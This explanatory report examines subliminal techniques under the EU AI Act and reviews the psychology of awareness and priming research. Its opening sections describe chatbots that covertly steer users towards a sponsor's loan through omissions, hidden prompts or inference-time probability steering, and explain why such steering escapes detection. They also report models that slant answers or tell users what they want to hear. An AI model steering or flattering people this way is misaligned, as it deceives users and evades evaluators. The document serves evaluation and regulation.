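On the broad reading, an omission that predictably changes decisions is one of the clearer candidates for a subliminal technique. Omissions are hard to test for because every answer leaves out most of what could be said, so the evaluator has to list beforehand what an answer should include. For a chatbot that steers debtors towards its owner's loan, the list might include the total repayment and the fact that banks offer cheaper loans.

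### Undisclosed steering

A company can also change a chatbot's answers without retraining the model. The usual way is a system prompt, a set of written instructions that the user does not see. A less visible way is to adjust the probabilities of words while the model is writing, which researchers call inference-time steering. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* describes it with a formula:

P′(w) ∝ P(w) × e^(λs(w))

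P(w) is the probability that the model gives to a next token w, s(w) is a score the company assigns to that token, and λ is the strength of the steering. P′(w) is the new probability, rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the loan chatbot is about to name its first recommendation, and the model gives the company's loan and a bank loan 50 per cent each. If λs is 0.41 higher for the company's loan, its odds rise by a factor of about 1.5, and the probabilities become 60 and 40 per cent. The bank loan still comes first in four answers out of ten, so no single answer looks suspicious. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the shift at the usual 5 per cent significance level, an evaluator would need about 390 answers from the steered system and another 390 from an unsteered one.

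The paper's term for the commercial version is "Probability Placement". A chatbot might mention a sponsor's product more often, describe it with words such as "reliable", and leave out its drawbacks while readily listing those of its rivals. None of this is a separate advertisement that could be labelled, as a sponsored search result can be.

A company can steer a model to produce any word probabilities Q it likes, provided Q uses only words the model might have produced anyway. Setting λs(w) to log(Q(w)/P(w)) turns P into exactly Q, because P × Q/P = Q. Another company could train a model that produces Q without steering. The two systems would give the same answers equally often, so an outsider could not tell from any number of conversations whether a slant came from steering or training.

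Anyone who has the unsteered model can still detect the difference that steering makes, but they would need inside access to learn its cause. The cause may matter less than it seems under Article 5(1)(a), because an effect is enough even without intent, but knowing it could help an authority decide whether to pursue the model's provider or the company that deployed it. The paper reports no experiments on readers, so it doesn't show whether users would notice a 60–40 tilt or act on it. It also reports no evidence that any major provider steers its answers in this way.

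A slant can come from the model itself, without a sponsor. *Advising or Convincing?* (Pradhan, Fore and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 220 contested questions, such as whether governments should cancel student debt. Each model first had to choose a side. Then, in fresh conversations, two users who leaned opposite ways each asked for help thinking the question through. Two other language models scored each reply from −4 to +4, with positive scores favouring the side the model had chosen. The average of the scores for the two users measures the pull towards the model's side, and half the difference between them measures how far the model follows the user. If the reply to the user who shares the model's side scores +3 and the reply to the other user scores +1, the pull is 2 towards the model's side and 1 towards the user's.

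When a model had chosen the side opposite the user's, 46 per cent of its replies criticised the user's position one-sidedly, compared with 16 per cent when it had chosen the same side. In 85 per cent of the critical replies, the model presented no view as its own. Disclosure ranged from none for Muse Glimmer to 42 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5. Pradhan and colleagues have not checked the automated scores against human judgements. Still, the result points to a real problem for readers, who can see that a reply is one-sided but not whether the evidence or the model's own view made it so.

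### Tailoring and drift

On public policy, three of the six models mostly supported whichever side the user favoured. Two people with opposite opinions could each believe that an independent adviser agreed with them. Asking again would not reveal the problem, because the system would still have, or be given, their opinions. They would have to compare answers with each other. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* describes a more deliberate version, in which a company steers users more strongly if their profiles suggest they are receptive. It presents this as technically feasible, not as something companies are known to do.

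Drift is the least tested feature in the table. Pradhan and colleagues suggest that someone who keeps consulting the same assistant is nudged towards its positions question by question. Their experiment used separate conversations with simulated users, so the effect on people is still a hypothesis. Testing it would require recording users' views at the start, since they may not remember them later, and comparing these users with people who used a different assistant or none. A company can also alter the assistant's steering from one week to the next under the same model name, so evaluators need to record the date and settings of every test.

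### Why comparison matters for testing

Careful reading offers little protection against a feature that shows up only when answers are compared. Providers therefore cannot assume that attentive users will notice it, and evaluators cannot find it by inspecting answers one at a time. The Act's test is also comparative, because it depends on whether people took a decision they would not otherwise have taken. Evaluators can make the comparison that users lack by removing the company's instructions, swapping the brand names or changing the user's profile.

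A test that compares two versions of a chatbot will find no difference if both learned the same slant in training. Comparing whole sets of answers can also miss a change that affects only a few of them. A similar problem arises in detecting services that secretly answer some requests with a cheaper model than the one they advertise. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) statistically compares two sets of answers. *API-TAIL* (2026) instead scores how unlikely each answer would be from the advertised model, corrects for any shift that affects the whole batch, and counts the outliers. With 200 answers, it had at least a 69 per cent chance of detecting a service that swapped models on a tenth of requests in 13 of 16 settings.

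That correction allows for the different settings and system prompts that honest services use. A standing instruction to favour the company's loan could also affect the whole batch, so a steered chatbot might pass. Evaluators looking for steering have to compare what the answers recommend as well as how typical their wording is.

### Voice, images and video

Chatbots that speak or produce images and video make the classical subliminal stimulus possible again. At 25 frames a second, a single frame lasts 40 milliseconds, within the range used in laboratory experiments, and a voice assistant could play quiet words beneath its own speech. Both cases fall under the narrow reading. Other uses of sound resemble framing in text, because people hear the sound but may not notice its effect on them. The European Commission gives background audio or images that make users more anxious as an example of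 purposeful manipulation.

An evaluator who suspects a hidden frame or a masked voice can look for it in a single recording by stepping through the video or separating the sounds. The evaluator doesn't need to compare the system with another version to show that the stimulus is there, but would still need an experiment to show that it changed anyone's behaviour.

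## How do psychologists show that someone was unaware?

An evaluator who finds a hidden frame in a video still has to show that viewers didn't see it. Psychologists have worked on this problem since the nineteenth century. Their standard experiment has one part that shows a stimulus affected people and another, called an awareness measure, that tests whether they noticed it. Most of the difficulty is with the awareness measure, because researchers use it to prove that awareness was absent.

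### Masked priming

In masked priming, a word, number or picture (the prime) appears for a few hundredths of a second between two patterns that hide it (the masks). The participant then responds to a clearly visible target. Meyen, Zerweck and colleagues (2020), in *Advancing Research on Unconscious Priming*, repeated a well-known 1998 experiment of this kind by Dehaene and colleagues. Each trial went as follows:

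1. A cross appeared for 417 milliseconds to show the participant where to look.
2. A mask of seven random letters appeared for 67 milliseconds.
3. The prime appeared for 42 milliseconds. It was the number 1, 4, 6 or 9, written as a digit or a word.
4. Another mask appeared for 67 milliseconds.
5. The target, a number from the same set, appeared for 200 milliseconds.
6. The participant pressed a key as quickly as possible to show whether the target was smaller or larger than five.

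The 24 participants answered 12 milliseconds faster on average when the prime and the target were on the same side of five. This priming effect shows that the prime had some influence. In the awareness test that followed, they saw the same kind of sequence, but now had to judge whether the prime was smaller or larger than five. If people do no better than guessing on such a test, researchers usually conclude that the prime worked unconsciously.

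The awareness question has to match the feature that produces the effect. This is one of ten recommendations in *Studying unconscious processing* (Stockart, Schreiber and colleagues, 2025), drawn up by 32 researchers with differing views. If the effect depends on a number's size, for example, asking only whether people saw a number could overstate their awareness, because they might notice the number without knowing its size. Asking for the exact digit could understate it.

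### Two thresholds

If experimenters show the prime for less and less time, people eventually say they saw nothing. The display time at which this happens is the subjective threshold. Many people can still guess better than chance at this threshold if they have to choose an answer. The objective threshold is the shorter display time at which their guesses become no better than chance. Researchers commonly credit this distinction to Cheesman and Merikle (1984).

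People deny seeing a stimulus between the two thresholds even though they can partly identify it, and researchers disagree about whether to call them unaware. Denials are weak evidence of unawareness because some people need to be surer than others before they report a stimulus. A correct guess is also weak evidence of awareness, since it might draw on unconscious processing. Experimenters who require guesses to be no better than chance may also weaken the stimulus until it can no longer affect anyone.

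Stockart and colleagues recommend collecting both kinds of evidence, on every trial if possible. Most of them prefer reports on a four-point scale: no experience, a brief glimpse, an almost clear image and a clear image. They would count only "no experience" as unaware. They also recommend catch trials, in which no stimulus appears, to measure how readily each person claims to have seen something.

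In the legal debate, "objective threshold" has a different meaning. Bermúdez and colleagues take their definition from Still and Still's 2018 work on subliminal information in computer interfaces. There, it is the point at which a stimulus becomes strong enough to affect behaviour, and a subliminal stimulus lies above it but below the subjective threshold. By this definition, a stimulus below the objective threshold cannot affect behaviour, whereas in the older usage whether it can is an open question for experiments. An authority that reads of a stimulus "above the objective threshold" therefore needs to know whether this means that people could identify the stimulus or that it changed what they did.

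### Measuring sensitivity

People differ in how readily they say "yes", so the number of times they report a stimulus is a poor guide to how well they perceive it. Researchers separate the two with a measure called d′ (d-prime):

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

Hits are the proportion of trials with a stimulus on which the person says "yes", and false alarms are the proportion of trials without one on which they say "yes". The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(60%) is about 0.25. Since d′ is z(hits) minus z(false alarms), someone with 60 per cent hits and 50 per cent false alarms has a d′ of about 0.25. A more cautious person with 30 per cent hits and 22 per cent false alarms says "yes" about half as often but has the same d′. A d′ of zero means that the person cannot tell trials with a stimulus from trials without one.

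When people sort single items into two categories, such as smaller and larger than five, researchers treat one category as the signal. Someone who favours neither answer and gets 55 per cent right has a d′ of 0.25. If people instead see two items together and pick the one with the signal, they can compare the two, which makes the task easier. The formula is then:

d′ = √2 × z(proportion correct)

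On this task, 55 per cent correct gives a d′ of only 0.18. A percentage therefore means little unless the researchers describe the task.

### Failing to find awareness

Suppose a participant can identify the prime 55 per cent of the time and takes a 40-trial test. Scoring significantly above chance at the usual 5 per cent level requires at least 26 correct answers, which this participant will get only about 13 per cent of the time. The other 87 per cent of the time, a researcher who treats a non-significant result as proof of unawareness will wrongly classify the participant as unaware. Detecting such slight awareness 80 per cent of the time would take about 620 trials.

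The 1998 priming experiment shows how a small test can miss awareness. Dehaene and colleagues chose a prime of 43 milliseconds because it was the longest that gave non-significant results in their two awareness tests, one taken by only six people and the other by seven. When Meyen and colleagues gave a similar test to 24 people, with 256 trials each, they found a d′ of 0.26, clearly above chance. Using only the first seven people and the first 112 trials of each, they got a slightly higher d′ of 0.31, but it was no longer significant.

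*Underpowered samples, false negatives, and unconscious learning* (Vadillo, Konstantinidis and Shanks, 2015) found that the problem is widespread. It reviewed 73 studies of contextual cueing, in which people search for a T among many Ls. Some layouts repeat, and people gradually find the T faster in those. At the end, researchers usually ask them which layouts they have seen before. If people do no better than chance, the researchers conclude that they learned the layouts unconsciously.

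Of 181 awareness tests, 21.5 per cent showed significant awareness, although chance alone would produce at most about 5 per cent. The median test had 16 participants. From the 96 tests reported in enough detail, Vadillo and colleagues estimated an average awareness effect of 0.31 standard deviations, which a test of 16 people would detect only about a fifth of the time. Even the tests that were not individually significant showed some awareness when pooled.

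One remedy is to report a confidence interval, the range of values that fit the data reasonably well. If someone gets 20 out of 40 right, the 90 per cent interval for their true accuracy runs from about 37 to 63 per cent, so they may not be purely guessing. With 500 correct out of 1,000, the interval runs from about 47 to 53 per cent.

An equivalence test turns this into a formal rule. The researcher decides beforehand how much awareness would matter, for example an accuracy of 55 per cent, and concludes that people were effectively unaware only if the upper end of the 90 per cent confidence interval falls below that limit. The 40-trial test fails and the 1,000-trial test passes. If people are guessing, a test needs about 620 trials to have an 80 per cent chance of passing. Lowering the limit to 51 per cent would raise the requirement to about 15,500 trials.

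An alternative is the Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit two hypotheses, here that people were aware and that they were not. Most of the 96 contextual cueing tests favoured unawareness, though none did so strongly, and some strongly favoured awareness. The studies therefore don't show that all such learning is conscious either.

*Increasing power for detecting awareness* (Lublinsky, Yaron and colleagues, July 2026) describes the latest improvement, which gets more information from the same answers. If everyone is guessing, probability theory fixes how much their scores should vary, so researchers don't need to estimate it from the sample. Suppose 20 people each complete 40 trials and average 54 per cent correct. Under pure guessing, the standard error of that average is 0.5/√800, or about 1.8 percentage points, so the group is 2.3 standard errors above chance.

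A second test looks for people who score far above or far below chance, because their scores can cancel out in an average. Some people score far below chance, perhaps because they mix up the keys. Lublinsky and colleagues reanalysed 79 effects from 15 papers. Their tests and three conventional ones agreed on 61 of them. In six cases only the new tests found awareness, and in three they missed awareness that two conventional tests had found. The new tests are a useful improvement, but they still need enough trials.

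### Selecting the unaware afterwards

Some researchers try to avoid the problem by analysing only the participants who scored at or below chance on the awareness test. If these people still show an effect, it seems it must be unconscious. In a much-cited study by Clark and Squire, for example, people learned to blink at a sound that came before a puff of air. They classified participants as unaware if they correctly answered 12 or fewer of 17 questions about the sounds, and found that these participants had learned to blink too.

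This reasoning fails because of regression to the mean, as Shanks (2016) explains in *Regressive research*. Any score combines what a person knows with luck, so a group picked for low scores includes many people who were just unlucky. Shanks simulated 200 people whose average performance score was 101. Those with awareness scores of zero or less still averaged 64 on performance, which a researcher might mistake for strong unconscious learning.

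Vadillo and colleagues give the equations for a similar simulation:

speed-up in milliseconds = 100s + 30e₁

awareness score = 0.3s + e₂

Here s is what the person has learned, with an average of 1, and e₁ and e₂ are independent random errors. Both scores depend on the same knowledge, so there is no separate unconscious knowledge. Yet the people who score zero or less on awareness are about 70 milliseconds faster on repeated layouts, compared with 100 for the whole group. If they took a second awareness test, they would average about 0.21, not far below the whole group's 0.30. The first test selected people whose scores were lowered by random error, along with some who had learned less.

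### Comparing unlike measures

Analysing the two parts of an experiment differently can also mislead, even when both have plenty of data. Meyen and colleagues illustrate this with the weights of newborn babies. Boys weigh slightly more than girls on average, so someone who knows only a baby's weight can guess its sex correctly about 55 per cent of the time, and seems to know almost nothing about it. But if the same person reports the weights of 3,000 girls and 3,000 boys, the difference between the two averages is unmistakable, even though the person had the same information both times.

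Priming studies often compare an awareness test, scored one guess at a time, with a priming effect averaged over thousands of trials. Because the priming effect comes out clearer, researchers conclude that people processed more unconsciously than consciously. To make the two measures comparable, Meyen and colleagues turn reaction times into guesses too. They count a response faster than that person's median as a guess that the prime and the target were both above five or both below it, then check whether the guess was right.

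Meyen and colleagues repeated the 1998 experiment. Guesses based on reaction times were 54.9 per cent correct (d′ = 0.25), and the participants' own guesses about the prime were also 54.9 per cent correct (d′ = 0.26). The reaction times therefore contained no more information about the prime than people could give when asked. Meyen and colleagues also reanalysed 15 influential studies, using assumptions that favoured unconscious processing, and found hardly any evidence that indirect measures were more sensitive than asking people directly.

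Stockart and colleagues note that turning reaction times into yes-or-no guesses discards information and might hide a real difference. This concern is fair, but the awareness test also discards information, since people must answer "smaller" or "larger" however confident they feel.

### Four criteria for a sound measure

The faults so far are statistical, but researchers can also ask the wrong question or ask it at the wrong time. *Unconscious influences on decision making* (Newell and Shanks, 2014) sets out four criteria for awareness measures. The table applies them to a chatbot that steers debtors towards its owner's loan.

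| Criterion | What it requires | How a test of the loan chatbot could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Factors that don't affect the behaviour should not affect the answers | Users deny noticing the bias because they don't want to seem gullible |
| Relevance | The questions should cover only information that bears on the behaviour | Researchers ask about the order of the loans, but users chose the one that sounded quickest |
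| Immediacy | People should answer during the decision, if this doesn't influence it, or as soon as possible afterwards | Users get the questions a week later |
| Sensitivity | People should have the best conditions for recall, such as the same cues as before | Users have to answer without seeing the conversation again |

Newell and Shanks use "reliability" to mean that a measure should be free from distortions such as the wish to please the experimenter. The word usually means that a measure gives consistent results when repeated.

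Relevance is the hardest criterion to meet. In an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson, people chose among four identical products, such as pairs of stockings. They tended to pick the one on the far right, said they had chosen it for its quality, and denied that its position had mattered. Newell and Shanks offer a simpler explanation than unconscious influence. People looked at the stockings from left to right and preferred each new pair if it seemed no worse than the last, so they tended to end up with the pair on the right. On this account, they were judging quality, and position mattered only because it set the order in which they looked. Newell and Shanks compare this to someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one, a choice nobody would say was unconsciously influenced by the day of the week.

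This is a good objection to a claim about how the mind works, but it is weaker under the broad reading of Article 5(1)(a). A shop that knows the last position sells best, and puts its most expensive stockings there, is using a technique its customers don't understand, even if they all give honest reasons for their choices. An evaluator could reasonably ask customers about position. Their answers would show whether they were unaware of the technique, but not whether they decided unconsciously.

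Newell and Shanks also distinguish several points at which a person can be unaware, much as the broad reading does. Asking a borrower only "Did you notice any bias?" therefore can't show what the borrower missed.

### The defence of unconscious influence

Newell and Shanks concluded that there was little convincing evidence of unconscious influence on decisions. Ogilvie and Carruthers (2014), in *Better tests of consciousness are needed*, welcome some of their methodological advice but reject this scepticism. They think people's reports are sometimes the best evidence of what they experience. If so, researchers can't dismiss a sincere "I saw nothing" just because the person then guessed well.

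Micher, Mazenko and Lamy (2024), in *Unconscious Processing Contaminates Objective Measures of Conscious Perception*, support this view with an experiment. Primes that people rated as invisible affected only their fast responses, while primes they had seen affected both fast and slow responses. If the "invisible" primes had really been faintly visible, their effects should have been more like those of the visible ones. Micher and colleagues conclude that unconscious processing helps people guess correctly on forced-choice tests.

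If they are right, a score of 55 per cent does not prove awareness, and Vadillo and colleagues may have counted some unconscious knowledge as conscious. Stockart and colleagues think there is no definitive way yet to decide between the two interpretations. The dispute is partly about what consciousness is, so larger samples alone won't settle it.

Researchers don't need to prove complete unawareness if they can find a double dissociation, in which one change to the experiment has opposite effects on influence and awareness. *Measuring unconscious cognition* describes this as the most powerful approach. With some masks, a longer delay between the prime and the mask makes the prime harder to see but strengthens its effect, which conscious perception alone can't easily explain. However, researchers have found such patterns mainly with simple stimuli, and some models with only one underlying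 process can also produce them. In a 2025 conference talk, *Better evidence for unconscious priming*, Meyen and Franz proposed combining double dissociations with direct comparisons of sensitivity.

### Which methods work for text?

Masks and exposure times don't help with ordinary chatbot answers, though they remain useful for video and, if adapted, for sound. Stockart and colleagues expressly exclude from "unconscious processing" cases where people perceive a stimulus but don't notice its effect on them, so masked priming is mainly relevant to the narrow reading. Contextual cueing is a closer parallel to text, because people see every letter and may miss only the pattern.

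The measure d′ works for text with little change. Researchers could give each participant one conversation, from either a steered or an unsteered chatbot, and ask whether the chatbot favoured the company's loan. "Yes" is a hit if the chatbot was steered and a false alarm if it was not. Participants should not see both versions, because real users have nothing to compare theirs with, and a side-by-side comparison would test what people can notice with help. Researchers could also vary the strength of the steering, as priming researchers vary exposure time, to find when readers begin to notice it.

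Getting enough answers is harder. A participant in a priming experiment can complete hundreds of trials in one session, but a conversation about debt takes several minutes, and anyone who has been asked about bias will look for it next time. After making a choice, each person can therefore give perhaps one answer unaffected by earlier questions. An equivalence test with a limit of 55 per cent would need about 620 people instead of 620 trials.

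Researchers can also compare influence and awareness on the same scale. Suppose 60 per cent of people using a steered chatbot choose the company's loan, compared with 50 per cent of those using an unsteered one. If the groups are equally large, someone who knew only which loan each person chose could correctly guess that person's chatbot 55 per cent of the time. In a large enough experiment, the difference in choices would be highly statistically significant. But if participants could also tell 55 per cent of the time whether their chatbot was steered, the result would not show that the steering influenced them more than they noticed.

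Regression to the mean is as much a problem here as in the laboratory. Researchers who analyse only the users who say they noticed nothing will include some who did notice but forgot, misunderstood the question or preferred not to admit it. They can avoid this selection by randomly assigning some users to a disclosure arm, a group that learns about the possible steering before choosing. They can then compare the groups' choices without using a noisy awareness test to select whom to include.

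## Does subliminal influence change behaviour, and do the findings replicate?

Even a perfect measure of awareness shows only that people didn't notice something. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a subliminal technique must also be capable of influencing behaviour. The evidence that such techniques can do so ranges from a publicity stunt to effects that many laboratories have reproduced, and it tends to be weakest for the boldest claims.

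### Vicary's cinema

On 12 September 1957 James Vicary, an American market researcher, called a press conference about an experiment. According to Scientific American's *How Advertisements Manipulate Behavior*, a cinema in Fort Lee, New Jersey, had spent six weeks flashing "Eat popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" onto the screen every five seconds during the film *Picnic*. Vicary claimed that popcorn sales had risen by 57.7 per cent and Coca-Cola sales by 18.1 per cent.

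Vicary never published a report that anyone could check. Accounts differ on whether each flash lasted three milliseconds or a third of one, and one of the most detailed descriptions appeared in a magazine for schoolchildren (Pratkanis, 1992, *The Cargo Cult Science of Subliminal Persuasion*). When advertisers and officials demanded proof, Vicary demonstrated the machine. It sometimes broke down, and when it worked, audiences were unmoved. Henry Link, the president of a psychological testing company, then challenged him to a controlled test under independent supervision. Sales of popcorn and Coke did not change during the test.

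In 1958 the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation told viewers of a Sunday-night programme about Vicary's experiment and announced a test of its own. It flashed "Phone Now" 352 times, but telephone use did not rise. Nearly 500 viewers wrote in. None guessed the message, but many said they had felt an urge to eat or drink, presumably because they had just heard about the popcorn.

Vicary told the magazine *Advertising Age* in 1962 that the amount of data he had collected was "too small to be meaningful". Pratkanis reports that Vicary admitted making up the study to attract customers to a failing business, but the words Pratkanis quotes don't amount to that admission. On either account, there is no evidence that the flashes increased sales.

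The claim affected the law anyway. Britain and Australia banned subliminal advertising, and American regulators ruled that a broadcaster could lose its licence for broadcasting it. By the early 1980s, 81 per cent of Americans in one survey had heard of subliminal advertising, and more than two-thirds of those believed it worked.

### Tapes with the wrong labels

By 1987 Americans were spending about $50 million a year on subliminal self-help tapes. Buyers heard music or ocean waves that supposedly covered spoken sentences such as "My ability to remember and recall is increasing daily". Greenwald, Spangenberg and colleagues (1991), in *Double-Blind Tests of Subliminal Self-Help Audiotapes*, ran the same experiment three times, with 237 people who wanted a better memory or higher self-esteem.

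Pratkanis, who worked on the experiments, describes the first. Volunteers took three memory tests and three self-esteem tests, listened to a tape every day for five weeks, and took the tests again. Half of them had a tape with the wrong label, so some people who thought they were improving their memory were playing the self-esteem tape, and vice versa. This separates the effect of the hidden sentences from the effect of expectation. Memory should improve in people who played the memory tape if the sentences worked, but in people whose tape was labelled as a memory tape if expectation caused the improvement.

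The test scores followed neither the tape's content nor its label. Across the three experiments, everyone improved somewhat in both memory and self-esteem, whichever tape they had. But people's beliefs about themselves did follow the label. More than a third, and about half in the first experiment, thought they had improved in the area it named, according to the National Academies' *Subliminal Self-Help*, a chapter by an expert committee that reviewed techniques for improving performance.

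However, the tapes may not have been a fair test of hidden speech. The committee reports that Merikle analysed the sound on several commercial tapes and found no trace of speech. Listeners couldn't tell a tape with messages from an otherwise identical one without them. If the tapes in the 1991 experiments were similar, they contained no speech that could have affected listeners, and the result shows only that the products didn't work.

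The finding about belief does not depend on what was on the tapes. The label led these volunteers to expect an influence, and they reported one that did not exist. If evaluators ask people whether a chatbot steered them, some will probably say yes because of the question, while others might deny an influence they had noticed.

### Flashed brands and thirsty people

Decades later, researchers returned to Vicary's idea, suggesting that a hidden message might influence people if they already want what it offers. In *Subliminal priming and persuasion*, Strahan, Spencer and Zanna (2002) flashed words related to thirst. The words changed the behaviour of thirsty people and made an advert for a thirst-quenching drink more persuasive to them, but had no such effect on people who weren't thirsty.

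Karremans, Stroebe and Claus (2006) flashed the brand name "Lipton Ice" 25 times, for 23 milliseconds each time, while participants did a visual detection task. A control group got the meaningless "Npeic Tol" instead. Everyone then made an imaginary choice between Lipton Ice and Spa Rood, a mineral water, and said how thirsty they were. Thirstier people were more likely to choose Lipton Ice, but only in the group that had been flashed the brand name. In a second experiment, the researchers made half the participants thirsty with a salty sweet, and again the flashed name increased choices of Lipton Ice only among the thirsty.

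Bermeitinger, Goelz and colleagues (2009), in *The hidden persuaders break into the tired brain*, saw two gaps in this work. Nobody had drunk anything, and different participants were tested on whether they could see the flashes, by having to report the word. Choosing between two answers is easier than reporting a word, so the original test could have missed partial awareness.

Bermeitinger and colleagues had 64 people play a computer game with breaks for eating dextrose tablets, which the researchers offered as an aid to concentration. The tablets came in two bowls with different invented logos. During the game, one of the logos flashed for 10 milliseconds at a time, 24 times in each two-minute round. The more tired people said they were, the more they favoured tablets from the bowl with the flashed logo. In a separate test, each person had 50 trials at identifying which logo had appeared,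 and on average they did no better than chance.

The correlation between tiredness and this preference was 0.34, so tiredness accounted for about 12 per cent of the variation. That is a respectable effect for a laboratory study, but the experimenters did not manipulate tiredness, so other differences between tired and alert people could explain the correlation. Both bowls also stood next to the player. Bermeitinger and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how long the effect lasts or whether it would still influence people who had to go to a shop.

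*Effects of subliminal brand priming on subsequent consumer choice?*, a later conference presentation by Huestegge, describes two attempts to reproduce the thirst effect. The first, with 230 people, found some hints of it. The second made 146 people as thirsty as possible, the condition in which the priming should have worked best, and found no effect. If half of them were shown the brand name, this experiment had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the brand's share of choices from 50 to about 72 per cent, but it could easily have missed a smaller rise.

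The blog Replication Index, which examines the reliability of psychological research, reports the result of an older meta-analysis, apparently Trappey's from 1996, in *Is Subliminal Manipulation Really the Threat?* (2026). The meta-analysis combined the results of many studies and put the correlation between subliminal advertising and consumer choice at 0.059. If half of all consumers choose a brand, that correlation means roughly 53 per cent of those who got the hidden message would choose it, compared with 47 per cent of those who didn't. An experiment would need about 2,250 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference that small, around ten times as many as Huestegge's larger experiment had.

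A warning may be enough to remove any effect there is. Verwijmeren and colleagues (2013) flashed a brand name for 17 milliseconds to some of their 173 students. According to the British Psychological Society, warning thirsty students beforehand protected them from the brand name's influence. The Society suggests that people may also be fairly safe when they are already cautious, for instance before an expensive purchase. It adds that the warning in this experiment was obviously relevant to the decision, and that nobody knows how long such protection lasts.

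### Masked words and reaction times

Pratkanis distinguishes perceiving a hidden stimulus from being persuaded by it. By 1992 he had collected more than 200 academic papers and found no clear evidence of persuasion, but considerable evidence that people take in information they say they didn't see. Epley, Savitsky and Kachelski make a similar distinction in Skeptical Inquirer (1999). They defend some subliminal effects as real but dismiss self-help tapes, backward messages in songs and the word "sex" on ice cubes.

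The effects with the best support are small changes in how quickly people respond. In an experiment by Cheesman and Merikle (1984), which the National Academies committee describes, people had to name a colour as fast as they could just after a colour word had appeared. They were faster when the word matched the colour:

- When the word was clearly visible, a match saved them about 95 milliseconds.
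- When they said they saw nothing but could still guess the word 66 per cent of the time (chance was 25 per cent), it saved about 40 milliseconds.
- When their guesses were no better than chance, it saved less than 10 milliseconds, which was practically nothing.

The effect therefore faded as people became less able to identify the word. This fits Meyen and colleagues' suspicion that many "unconscious" effects depend on information that people could report if asked in the right way.

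Greenwald, whose experiments had discredited the tapes, later found a way to produce masked priming reliably. According to the University of Washington's *UW psychologists develop first reproducible method showing subliminal messages can influence behavior* (1996), the method required a gap of no more than a tenth of a second between the prime and the target, and pressure to answer quickly. Greenwald described unconscious cognition as "a pretty dumb but fast processor", which suggests that it might help someone recognise a word but would probably not be able to compare two loans.

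Van den Bussche and colleagues (2009) combined 88 results on masked words and found an average effect of d = 0.80. Unlike d′, d measures the size of an effect, as the difference between two averages in standard deviations. By convention 0.80 is large, but reaction times in these tasks vary so little that a large d can correspond to a difference nobody would notice, such as the 12 milliseconds in the number experiment that Meyen and colleagues repeated.

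These effects usually vanish within a few hundred milliseconds. In *Short- and Long-Term Effects of Conscious, Minimally Conscious and Unconscious Brand Logos*, Muscarella, Brintazzoli and colleagues (2013) tested whether familiar logos have a longer influence. They flashed logos such as McDonald's for 17 milliseconds, which they describe as near the threshold of consciousness, then asked people whether a string of letters was a word. When the letters appeared a third of a second after the logo, people recognised the matching brand name 55 milliseconds faster than another brand's name. With a five-second gap, the advantage was still 26 milliseconds.

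Five seconds is a long interval for this kind of research and would be long enough to matter for a button on a screen. But the logo helping people recognise the word "MCDONALD'S" doesn't show that it made them want to eat there. Its effect on related words such as "hamburger" was reliable only at the shortest interval.

### Old age and slow walking

The most famous priming experiment used words that participants could plainly see. Bargh, Chen and Burrows (1996) gave students scrambled words to rearrange into sentences. For half the students, some of the words related to old age. Someone then timed the students as they walked down the hall. In two experiments with only 30 students each, those who had read the old-age words walked more slowly, by 1.04 standard deviations in one and 0.79 in the other.

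The students read every word and were supposedly unaware only of the words' influence on their walking, so the experiment is relevant only to the broad reading of "subliminal".

Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2012) repeated the experiment with more people and timed them automatically. The old-age words made no difference to walking speed. In a second experiment, they led some experimenters to expect slower walking and others to expect faster walking. Participants who had read the old-age words walked more slowly, but only if the experimenter expected it. When asked directly, some participants could name the theme of the words, but nearly all denied any connection with their walking.

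Bargh replied that the original experimenters had not known which students had read which words. If so, their expectations probably didn't cause the 1996 result, but this doesn't explain why the effect failed to appear with a larger sample and better timing. Bargh also suggested that Belgian students might not associate old age with slowness, but Doyen and colleagues had chosen their words after asking 80 people what they associated with old age. One of the team later said they had run another study to address Bargh's criticisms, and that it also failed to find the effect.

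Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026) argues that there was reason to doubt the elderly-priming effect as early as 1998. That year, Dijksterhuis and colleagues compared old-age words with neutral ones and found differences of only 0.25 and 0.29 standard deviations, neither statistically significant. They treated this as a side issue in a paper about something else. Later papers also presented failures to find the basic effect as refinements of it, reporting that priming worked only in certain people or conditions.

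The post combines 15 tests published by 2012 and corrects for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish successes. It estimates an effect of d = 0.42, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.71. A new study, however large, might find anything from −0.10 to 1.03. If the true effect were 0.42, two experiments with 30 students each would both succeed only about 4 per cent of the time. The earlier studies had therefore not established an effect that Doyen and colleagues' failure could overturn.

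### What the averages hide

Defenders of behavioural priming point to evidence beyond the one experiment about walking. Weingarten, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *From Primed Concepts to Action*, combined 352 effects from 133 studies in which people incidentally read words connected with an action or goal. Their summary of the work, *On Priming Action*, reports an average effect size of 0.33 or 0.35, depending on the statistical model, and concludes that publication bias had little influence on it. The effect was stronger when people valued the goal.

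*Priming Behavior* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2023) covered a wider range of primes, including money and religion, and found an average effect of 0.37 standard deviations across 862 effects from 351 studies. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen person who had seen the prime would score higher than one who hadn't about 60 per cent of the time.

Averages like these are hard to trust because a meta-analysis of selectively published studies is biased by that selection. One sign of this bias is that small studies report larger effects, since they need a large effect to reach significance and get published. Dai and colleagues found this pattern. One of their corrections, which estimates what a study with no sampling error would find, lowered the average to 0.29. They conclude that priming is real.

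Replication Index's *Priming* (2026) disputes this, mainly because of the preregistered studies. In these, researchers publicly commit to a hypothesis and an analysis before they collect data, so they can't pick whichever analysis gives the result they want. Only 3 of the 224 reports that Dai and colleagues used were preregistered, and the average effect in those 3 was 0.02. Replication Index is openly hostile to priming research, and its author says the journal that published the meta-analysis wasn't interested in a correction. But the 0.02 figure comes from Dai and colleagues' own data.

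Dai and colleagues rightly note that three reports are too few to prove that priming never works. But an earlier meta-analysis of money priming by Lodder and colleagues (2019) also gives reason for doubt, because both published and unpublished studies showed a significant effect while preregistered ones did not. The best-controlled studies have so far found little, but researchers who believe that an effect of 0.37 exists could feasibly test it with about 115 people in each group.

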